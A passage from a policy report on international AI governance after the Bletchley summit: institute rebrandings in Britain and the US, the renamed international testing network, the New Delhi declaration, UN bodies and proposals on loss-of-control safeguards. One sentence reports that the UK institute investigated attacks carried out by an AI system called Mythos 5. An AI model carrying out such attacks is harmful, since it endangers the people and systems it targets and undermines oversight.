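Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the change would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. MacCarthy thought the new name just described what the institute already did. In late 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, so in these cases the companies kept the promise they made at Bletchley to support outside testing.

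Rachovitsa wrote that both institutes had narrowed their work to security alone, and that the British one had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material. She defines security as protecting AI from outside attackers, while safety also covers harm that nobody intended. She may be right that bias and fairness received less attention, a possibility that also worried MacCarthy. But AISI has since investigated the attacks by Mythos 5, which are a safety problem by her definition.

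The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Rachovitsa, the federal standards agency that houses it told scientists working with the centre to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The centre has focused on what it calls "demonstrable risks".

Meanwhile, the institutes had begun to work together. At the Seoul summit, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. They acted on it in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco (ISED, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The members ran joint tests of AI models, but the United States skipped the second and third rounds.

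Britain and the United States proposed taking "safety" out of the network's name too, and the other members at first refused. The head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". But by December 2025 the members had agreed to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the United States as a member. The network has since met in Seoul and issued a guide to good practice in testing, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. Its work is now more technical and less visible than a summit, and it has continued after leaders lost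 interest in the subject.

### New Delhi and the next meetings

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, but India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration attracted more support than the one in Paris. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three more countries had joined by 24 February. Britain, the United States and China all endorsed the declaration, according to ThePrint (2026).

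They could agree partly because the declaration committed them to little. It sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, including "secure and trusted AI", economic growth, science and access to AI resources, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The declaration contains so few firm promises that it is difficult to say what keeping or breaking them would involve.

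Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of something like this in his RUSI article. He thought it would be a mistake for India to combine growth, inclusion and extreme risks in one summit, because the summit would be weak on all three. He wanted separate talks about the most advanced models, narrow enough for the United States to accept.

Governments are also working through the United Nations. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing AI, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel gives every UN member a stake in a scientific assessment of AI, whereas Bengio's report grew out of the much smaller Bletchley meeting.

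Besides attending the next summit, in Geneva, Britain can raise the subject through its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published in December by the London think tank Chatham House, that Britain should use the presidency to lead on international safeguards against loss of control. That would put the original worry at Bletchley back on leaders' agenda, but he thinks the effort needs both the United States and China to take part.

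Britain may first have to settle its own position. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI rules while struggling to agree on how far they should go and which risks they should cover. In an earlier Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider how a crisis could end the international stalemate by pushing governments to coordinate, and what governments should prepare beforehand.
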